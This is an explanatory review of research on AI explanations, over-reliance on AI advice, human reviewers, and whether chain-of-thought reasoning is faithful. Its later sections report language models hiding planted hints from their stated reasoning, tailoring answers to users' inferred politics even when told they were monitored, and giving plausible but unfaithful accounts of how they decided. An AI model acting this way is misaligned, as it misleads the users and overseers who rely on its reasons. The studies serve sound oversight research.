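The same calculation suggests when an explanation will make a difference. If a small maze takes 2 cents' worth of effort to solve, people will check the AI's answer with or without a highlighted path. For a large maze that takes 40 cents' worth, they will check only if an explanation makes checking much easier. The results largely followed this pattern. The mazes had 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side, and 731 people took part across the five experiments.

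| Change | Maze | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path | Small or medium | No clear change |
| Adding a highlighted path | Large | Lower |
| Replacing written steps with a highlighted path | Medium or large | Lower |
| Turning the path blue after it crossed a wall | Large | Fell to 0% |
| Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents | Large | Lower |

The written steps did no better than showing the AI's answer alone. The 0% result came from only 15 people, but it suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they can immediately see that it is wrong.

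In the fifth experiment, participants chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and fewer credits for solving it with both the answer and an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written steps. People therefore seem to judge reasonably well how much effort an explanation will save, at least once they have tried it.

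Most of these results don't prove that people decided whether to check. The researchers recorded final answers, so someone who accepted a wrong exit may have skipped the check, or may have traced the written steps and lost their place. The effect of the bonus is better evidence that people decided, because only the reward changed while the mazes and explanations stayed the same. But money was not the only motive. Participants in the first three experiments earned nothing extra for correct answers, and some participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

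Unlike most AI explanations, a highlighted path also contains everything needed to verify the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. A loan officer who reads that debt lowered an applicant's score by 13 points can't tell from this whether the applicant would have repaid. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP give only a rough idea of how a model works and may not show whether a particular prediction is correct. In the inequality, this means a low q. If checking an explanation would catch only one error in twenty, the expected gain in the maze example falls from 9 cents to about half a cent, so even a chart that takes 3 cents' worth of effort isn't worth studying. People who ignore such explanations may be choosing sensibly, even if they would do well to check the AI's answer in some other way.

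This may explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* points out that some used tasks people could easily do themselves, such as judging whether a film review was positive, and others used explanations as hard to follow as the task. It also notes that developers have few methods that make checking much easier than doing the task by hand.

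The account also fits the students who set rental prices. A student who thinks the AI is rarely wrong has a low p, and one who doesn't expect to understand its reasons has a low q and perhaps a high c. Either belief would make asking seem pointless. Chan's second experiment suggests that such estimates can be badly wrong, since participants valued the explanation less when it became more useful.

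Chan's main experiment needs another term on the right-hand side, because the explanation could reveal something participants would rather not know. This may be why money had opposite effects in the two sets of experiments. In the mazes, people earned the bonus by catching the AI's errors, so a larger bonus made them less likely to accept a wrong answer. In the loan experiment, the bonus depended on repayment, and learning that the AI had discriminated could only make it harder to follow the profitable advice. Higher stakes will therefore encourage reviewers to check for a problem only if they stand to gain from finding it. A loan officer whose pay depends on repayment has a reason to look for bad loans the AI approved, but much less reason to look for good applicants it refused.

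## What explanations do to the accuracy of decisions

People who would rather have a human's advice often follow an AI's advice just as readily. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, found this in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, describes the experiments. Most participants first said they would prefer a human financial adviser to an AI one. They then decided how much to invest, with real money at stake, and could change the amount after seeing a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser.

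In all three experiments, the AI's recommendations changed people's decisions about as much as the human's did. In one of them, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's advice.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) reports two experiments of this kind, with 138 and 578 people, which are probably two of the same three. The average preference in the first experiment was 56.8 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average weight of advice was 0.43, which means people moved a little less than halfway to the recommendation on average.

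An average of 56.8 is close to indifference, so it isn't very surprising that people listened to both advisers. The preference question also asked them to compare two advisers, whereas during the task they only had to judge one recommendation. People's stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference did. In a conference abstract under the same title, the researchers suggest that preferring advice and using it are independent. That seems too strong, because people with strong preferences did take more advice from the adviser they preferred.

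*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports a wider gap between choice and behaviour in three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. Yet when they could choose their own adviser, a majority chose the professional. The two sets of recommendations had different authors, so ChatGPT's may have been more convincing, which people apparently didn't expect before they saw the recommendations.

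However, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions, according to a summary by the American Marketing Association. Differences between tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people acted more on advice labelled as coming from AI when they thought machines were good at the task, and investing may be such a task.

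Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's recommendations were good, so their results can't show whether people were right to follow them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points.

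Telling people that a bank with an interest in their choice had provided the chatbot did not weaken the chatbot's influence. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund also swayed people, but less. On these figures, a chatbot would have to promote the better fund about 60% of the time to do no harm on average, because 0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30. But the chatbot gave its recommendation and arguments together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the arguments.

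### Explaining right and wrong advice

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of explanations in an experiment with 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese medical school. Each student worked through 15 written cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each case had five possible medicines, only one of which was correct.

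Students first divided 100 points among the medicines according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, with or without a written rationale, and divided the points again. Accuracy here is the share of points students put on the correct medicine. The payment rule rewarded students for stating honest probabilities, and better answers also increased a donation to patients with the nerve disease ALS.

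GPT-4o was right in 73% of cases. The students had answered about 62% of questions correctly in a preliminary test, so its advice could have improved their accuracy.

| | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (73% of decisions) | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong (27% of decisions) | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The net effect depends on how often each change occurs:

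0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points

If a is the share of cases the AI gets right, the gain and the loss cancel out when 6.3a = 4.9(1 − a), which gives a = 4.9 / 11.2, or about 44%. Rationales would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more often than that, provided the 6.3 and 4.9 figures stayed the same. Those figures would probably change for a much worse AI, since students who knew it was wrong half the time would presumably take its reasons less seriously.

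The calculation also treats gains and losses as equally important. With GPT-4o's accuracy, rationales would do more harm than good only if a point lost to a wrong recommendation mattered more than about three and a half times as much as a point gained from a right one. Khanna and colleagues call their result a paradox and stress the harm, but by their own figures, giving every student a rationale is better than giving none.

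The results are a weaker argument for having the students review the AI at all. Students averaged about 68% accuracy without rationales and 71% with them, but they would have averaged 73% by putting all 100 points on GPT-4o's recommendation every time. The rationales improved accuracy by bringing students closer to fully accepting the advice, much as the written explanations did in the used-car experiment.

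### Why the reasons worked in both directions

Khanna and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how far a recommendation should change someone's mind. Let p be the probability that a student first gives to the recommended medicine, μ the AI's accuracy, and w the extra weight that a rationale adds. The student's new probability for that medicine is

p·μ·w / (p·μ·w + (1 − p)·(1 − μ)/4)

The formula divides the AI's error rate by 4 because a mistaken AI could have recommended any of four wrong medicines. Without a rationale, w is 1, so a student who starts at 30% and knows that the AI is right 73% of the time should move to 82%. If a persuasive rationale doubles w, the student moves to 90%. That would be the correct response to an AI that was right 84% of the time.

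In this model, w is as large for wrong recommendations as for right ones, because a language model writes equally fluent reasons for both. Khanna and colleagues contrast this with human explanations, in which hesitation and hedging can hint that the speaker is unsure. Equal fluency is an assumption of the model, though the results broadly match its predictions.

The researchers also applied the formula in reverse, using how far each student moved to calculate how accurate the student seemed to think the AI was.

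| | Implied accuracy without rationale | Implied accuracy with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

All four figures are above the true accuracy of 73%. Khanna and colleagues emphasise that when the explained AI's advice was right, students treated it as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. But the gap was already 10.9 points without any rationale, so the rationales made an existing tendency somewhat worse.

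Some of this apparent over-reliance may be reasonable, because the calculation treats a rationale as containing no useful information. In one case, the rationale listed a heart patient's cholesterol and triglyceride levels beside the recommended targets. A student who had forgotten the targets could learn them from the rationale and would then be justified in moving further than the recommendation alone warranted.

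When the AI was wrong, rationales made students more certain of their final answers. The increase was equivalent to going from putting about 91% of their points on a favourite medicine to about 94%. Rationales also made students revise their answers more, with a larger increase after wrong recommendations than after right ones. Khanna and colleagues conclude that rationales impaired students' ability to tell good advice from bad. Part of the difference in revision may instead arise because students who already agree with a correct recommendation have little to revise.

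### Giving up a correct answer

The averages combine students who needed the AI's help with students who didn't. Khanna and colleagues separated the two groups by whether the medicine a student initially thought most likely was correct.

| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
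| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Rationales mainly helped students who had started with the wrong medicine and received correct advice, and nearly all the harm fell on those who had started with the right medicine and received incorrect advice. The students in this second group are in the position of a reviewer who could catch the AI's mistake. Without a rationale, they ended up with only about 36% of their points on the correct medicine, and a rationale reduced that share by two-fifths.

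An exploratory analysis suggests that the harm was worst for students who were competent but appropriately uncertain. Rationales lowered their accuracy by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by only 3.6 when it was right. At those rates, the AI would have to be right about 78% of the time for these students to break even, slightly more often than GPT-4o was. Weaker students who were sure of their wrong answers benefited most. A hospital that tested rationales on its least knowledgeable staff could therefore wrongly conclude that rationales also help the staff it most needs to catch errors.

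Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing the AI's uncertainty would help. Half of the students saw a single recommendation, and half saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another.

| Format | AI right, no rationale | AI right, with rationale | AI wrong, no rationale | AI wrong, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
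| Two choices with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the AI was wrong, a rationale lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they saw a single recommendation. The researchers conclude that probabilities make the harm worse, perhaps because a convincing rationale makes an uncertain suggestion seem confident. The table also allows another reading, because students who saw probabilities were still more accurate on the AI's errors than students who saw a single recommendation, with or without a rationale. They had more accuracy to lose because seeing probabilities had already helped them.

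The 3.5-point difference between the two losses is also uncertain. Its standard error is roughly 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that probabilities alone helped students resist wrong advice, and that adding a rationale undid much of that benefit.

### Reasons that the reader can check

Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that written rationales did badly on one kind of problem and well on another. This may be because readers have enough information to check the AI's answer on some tasks but not on others. A medical student can compare a rationale with the patient's test results, but the case notes don't show whether the AI has picked the best medicine for those results. On other tasks, the text includes everything the reader needs to check the answer.

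On visual puzzles, people who saw written rationales were the least likely to recover from the AI's errors. They recovered 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probabilities instead, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055). On logic questions like those in law-school admissions tests, people were most accurate with written rationales, at 72.5%.

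The rules of a logic question are written in words, so a reader checking a rationale's claim that one person can't sit next to another can look for the rule that forbids it. A rationale for a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, and the reader has to picture those shapes before comparing them with the puzzle. Checking then takes more effort, so people will do less of it, according to the cost-benefit account that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the contrast supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

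A reader's prior knowledge should matter for the same reason. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) describes two experiments in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. Explanations from a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as Khanna and colleagues found among students. Experienced physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right. Presumably they could check the explanation against the skin, which a lay person may not know how to do.

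This seems to conflict with the finding that rationales did the most harm to competent students. But those students were uncertain and still in training, and they were choosing medicines from written notes. A reviewer may need more experience to find the flaw in an argument than to get the answer right unaided.

For some decisions, even an expert has little to check. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only its recommendation to pass or reject a proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Both groups with AI did better than the group without it, as judged against more thorough assessments by experts. Evaluators who saw rationales followed the AI more often than those who saw only recommendations, but their decisions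 were no better.

An evaluator can check whether a proposal lacks a budget, but not whether the idea will fail. The researchers also warn that rationales may lead evaluators to reject more of the promising proposals. These mistakes are hard to discover because nobody finds out what a rejected project would have achieved.

### Results across many experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference.

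An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people who used an AI that explained its advice made better decisions than people working alone. But it found no improvement over the same kind of AI without explanations. The benefit over working alone therefore seems to have come mainly from the advice.

Explanations can change many decisions even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero. If rationales had the effects that Khanna and colleagues measured, they would leave average accuracy unchanged when the AI was right 44% of the time. Researchers often include more AI errors than a working system would make, so that they have enough to study, and this moves their averages towards that break-even point. Both meta-analyses also cover mostly older systems, whose explanations were more often charts and highlighted words than fluent paragraphs. The meta-analyses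 are therefore better evidence about feature attributions than about the written rationales that reviewers now see.

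## Whether AI explanations deserve distrust

GPT-4o's rationales made medical students more likely to follow its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so readers seem to respond to how convincing a reason sounds. Whether they should be more suspicious depends partly on whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to the advice.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered causally and correctly describes how those factors led to the output. It doesn't have to list every calculation. Whether an explanation is plausible depends on how sensible it sounds to the reader. Suppose a bank's model marks an applicant down mainly because the application arrived at three in the morning. If the bank said "Your debt is high for your income", the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.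 Most applicants would find the faithful explanation, "You applied at night", absurd, so someone who judged the two by how sensible they sound would believe the wrong one.

### Two methods, two main reasons

Many feature attributions come from software that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME, the method that exposed the snow-detecting wolf classifier, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each through the model and records the scores. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to those scores, giving more influence to copies that are closer to the original. LIME presents the weights in that formula as its explanation.

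Take an invented model that uses only income and debt, both in thousands of pounds:

score = 55 + income − 4 × debt, where any debt above 8 counts as 8

An applicant who earns £24,000 and owes £12,000 scores 55 + 24 − 32 = 47. LIME might try these copies:

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| £26,000 | £12,000 | 49 |
| £22,000 | £12,000 | 45 |
| £24,000 | £14,000 | 47 |
| £25,000 | £10,000 | 48 |
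| £23,000 | £13,000 | 46 |

The score rises by one point for every extra £1,000 of income. It doesn't change with debt, because every copy owes more than £8,000. The formula that fits these results is 23 + 1 × income + 0 × debt, so only income appears to have mattered.

SHAP instead compares the applicant with a baseline. If the average applicant earns £30,000 and owes £5,000, the baseline score is 55 + 30 − 20 = 65, 18 points above this applicant's. Income accounts for 6 of those points and debt for the other 12, so debt appears to matter most.

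Both calculations are correct. Paying off £1,000 would not help this applicant, but debt is still the main reason for the below-average score. If a letter gave only the most important factor, the applicant couldn't tell which comparison the bank had made. LIME's result also depends on how much it changes the data. With larger changes, some copies would show a debt below £8,000, and debt would start to affect the result.

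For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often run into such conflicts. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, with a bankruptcy counting towards refusal in one and against it in the other.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their models predicted a defendant's risk score from seven facts. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods tended to rank those facts in opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more about a model that sorted news stories by topic, where every word is a feature. But LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the parts of photographs very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

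Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 practitioners and researchers and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing this way favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them.

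*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both miss the factors that drove a decision. Developers can also manipulate explanations. Krishna and colleagues cite research on "fair washing", which makes a biased model look fair, and on attacks that fool LIME and SHAP. An applicant who doubts a bank's motives therefore has some reason to doubt its explanations.

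### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Language models often write out a series of steps before they answer, known as a chain of thought. It reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether it is one, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked models which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, a model correctly chose Mississippian. When the researchers added that a Stanford professor thought the answer was Hohokam, the model switched. In one response, it wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it wrote only that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds. The hints typically changed 10% to 30% of answers. Models also change their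 answers for no obvious reason 1% to 5% of the time, so the hints caused most of the switches.

In an early version of this test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave a subtler hint by rearranging multiple-choice options so that the right answer in the examples was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

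By 2025, developers had released reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length. Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. For the professor hint, Chua and Evans found rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 but only 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training.

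Chua and Evans also found a possible cause of the omissions. They had GPT-4o grade pairs of answers, one that acknowledged the hint and one that didn't. GPT-4o gave higher grades to the answers that left the hint out, for every model and hint they tested. Developers have often trained models on such grades, which could teach the models to write plausible reasoning instead of faithful reasoning.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning 69.7% of the time on average, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. For these figures, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a strict judge, checking whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a looser method that counted any matching keyword as an acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases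 to a panel of models.

| Hint | Strict judge | Looser method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data label gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

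The gap for the professor hint shows that the results depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases the strict judge did not classify it as presenting the professor's opinion as decisive. Differences in method may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints. The newer figures are therefore only weak evidence that models have become more faithful.

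Many users see only the final answer, which usually doesn't mention the hint. In a rough keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. But a short answer that gives no reasons would also omit the hint, so the count doesn't measure how often the answers gave a false reason.

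Hints can also reach a model by accident, because AI assistants now read people's emails and files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions along with clues to the user's politics. One question was how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. When a model's answer matched the user's views, they measured how often its reasoning included an explicit decision to suit the user.

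For all 15 models, this happened less often when the model had to infer those views from raw material, such as browsing history, than when it saw a summary. It also happened less often when the clue came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate this second difference.

Each question had only two sides, so some answers would have matched the user's views by coincidence. Still, an assistant that reads a loan officer's emails could adapt its recommendation to the officer's opinions, and the officer might then mistake its explanation for independent support. Work in 2026 by OpenAI and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, finds that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do.

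### Explanations as predictions

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning may omit a hint and be incomplete but still faithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In one setting this changed the answer in 60% of cases, so the written steps had contributed to those answers despite omitting the hint.

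They also had models write their reasoning repeatedly. Within 16 attempts, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. Repetition made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or data labels.

This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account, but it helps an applicant less, because they receive only one explanation. If that explanation omits the decisive factor, it will mislead the applicant even if every reason it gives played some part in the decision.

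Planted hints are also artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them, by asking models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again, now arguing that comparing places on different continents is meaningless.

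The model may have been biased towards "no" and then produced an argument to fit, although the different wording may also have led it to recall different facts. The researchers found large, systematic contradictions of this kind in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the hint about three-quarters of the time in the test by Chen and colleagues. A poor result on the hint test is therefore weak evidence that most of a model's ordinary explanations are false.

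Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what each would say about a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

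gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 30% (0.09 / 0.30). The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decided, but much less than a reader would need to predict their behaviour reliably.

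Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. In an income-prediction task, however, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed than when their sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly seem to have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task, rather than trying to hide social bias.

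Such explanations may help people less than they helped the predictor models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence that they understood the model from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The sample was small, and GPT-4 is an old model.

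These results concern models that explain their own answers. When a bank uses a language model to describe the output of a separate scoring model, the language model has only the information the bank gives it. If that is a LIME chart, the written rationale will also omit whatever the chart leaves out.

### How well people report their own reasons

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it. The position of the stockings is much like the hint in the hint test.

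In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the other one. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings. They seemed sincere, but those features could not have been why they chose the other face.

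In both experiments, little was at stake and the researchers tricked participants, so the results may overstate how often people are wrong about their reasons. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent, and then report how they had decided. The researchers inferred each person's decision process from their choices and compared it with the report. Accuracy varied a lot, but participants were often highly accurate, and more accurate than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

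People may report the considerations they deliberately weigh better than influences they don't notice. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* gives another example of an unnoticed influence. People like things more when they are familiar but typically don't mention familiarity as a reason. Language models show a similar pattern. Their explanations help people predict how they use the facts of a case but often omit outside influences such as the professor.

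The similarity may be superficial, but it weakens the argument for a double standard in which people distrust an AI's reasons and accept an official's. One practical difference favours AI, because researchers can change one fact in a case and run the model again, but they can't make an official forget the case and decide it afresh.

### When a reader needs the real reason

Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and estimate that 21.7% relied on it as an account of how a model works, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. On this view, people are right to be sceptical of AI explanations, and discounting them is a smaller mistake than building research on them.

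But general scepticism also leads people to reject good advice. Peters and Visser argue that people avoid over-reliance when they can identify reasons not to rely on a system, not merely when they are less willing to rely on it. People who can do this can sometimes use even an unfaithful explanation.

When the reason given is enough to establish the answer, it doesn't matter what produced the answer. In an example from the paper by Barez and colleagues, researchers traced the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. That explanation was unfaithful, but anyone can follow the steps, get 95 and know that the answer is right. The same goes for a highlighted path through a maze, or for a letter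 telling a graduate that the course requires ten credit points and she has eight.

Most loan decisions are different. An applicant may read in a refusal letter that their debt is £12,000, well above average, and confirm that this is correct. This doesn't show that the debt justified the refusal, because the bank may have lent to other people with the same debt. If the model had marked the applicant down for their postcode, every statement in the letter could be true while the letter concealed the discrimination. To know whether a decision was fair, a reader therefore needs a faithful reason, and can't get one by checking the facts in the letter.

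Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the model's input. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 attempts. The system's hypothesis was that the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the error. When it replaced them with "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, which supports that explanation. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI predict the results of such tests, so for now changing the input seems more dependable than using these tools.

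A bank could test whether debt was the real reason for refusing a loan by changing only the applicant's postcode and running the model again. An applicant who has only the refusal letter can't do this, and neither can a loan officer who sees only the score and its rationale. Even a reason that passes the test may be a bad one. If a model reliably marked people down for debts they had already repaid, its explanation would pass, and only someone who knew about the repayments would see the mistake.

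## What a human reviewer changes for the people affected

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an AI system's output, or can change it, before it takes effect. This reviewer's job is both to catch errors and to make the decision acceptable to the person it affects. A loan officer, for example, can correct a model that counts a debt the officer knows the applicant has repaid. A reviewer can do one and fail at the other. The medical students who saw GPT-4o's wrong advice often gave up a correct answer, but a patient told only that a trained person had checked the prescription might still have felt reassured.

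### How much involvement people want

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 online workers in the United States to rate the fairness of three public procedures on a scale from 1 to 7. In these procedures, the police predicted where violent crime would occur, a school predicted which applicants would graduate, and an immigration officer predicted where refugees would find work. Each participant read about only one way of dividing the work between the official and the algorithm.

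| Who decides | Policing | School | Refugees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Official who sees the algorithm's prediction and always analyses the case too | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Official who usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes analyses the case | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone, with no possibility of override | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

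Participants preferred an algorithm combined with a thorough official. They rated an official who usually relied on the algorithm about as fair as one who worked without it. The differences were modest, and even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint of the scale.

Participants preferred the thorough combination partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. Accuracy doesn't explain why they liked full automation least, because they thought the algorithm alone was about as accurate as the official alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not establish what else bothered them. They may have worried that nobody would be there to listen to an unusual case.

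The benefit of involving a human also depended on who the human was. In the policing scenario, participants rated the officer working alone no higher than the algorithm. The researchers suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers. In all three scenarios, participants rated the procedure without knowing its outcome, whereas a rejected applicant usually learns the outcome first and may judge the procedure by it.

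A much larger study suggests that the amount of checking matters even less in court cases. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants. People thought an algorithm's decision was less fair than a human's, but the difference disappeared if a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, and had the final say. This held fully for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals.

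The two studies had different results on whether thorough review makes a procedure seem fairer than cursory review does, but in both, a procedure with a cursory reviewer seemed about as fair as one run entirely by humans. A court or public office could therefore gain acceptance without giving its reviewers time to review the decisions. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing".

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), however, cite two earlier studies in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* in which adding a human supervisor made no significant difference to perceived fairness. For their own study, they interviewed 21 people who let out their homes about a system the city of Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The interviewees said they cared about whether a human took part, what type of model the city used and where the data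 came from.

The researchers then varied all three in an experiment with 223 people. Only the human's involvement clearly changed how participants saw the decision-maker. They considered a human working with an AI more capable and better-intentioned than an AI alone. Those who thought the decision-maker was capable and honest also tended to think the process was fair. Learning that the model follows fixed rules instead of estimating probabilities apparently does little to reassure hosts, though they may want to know about the model.

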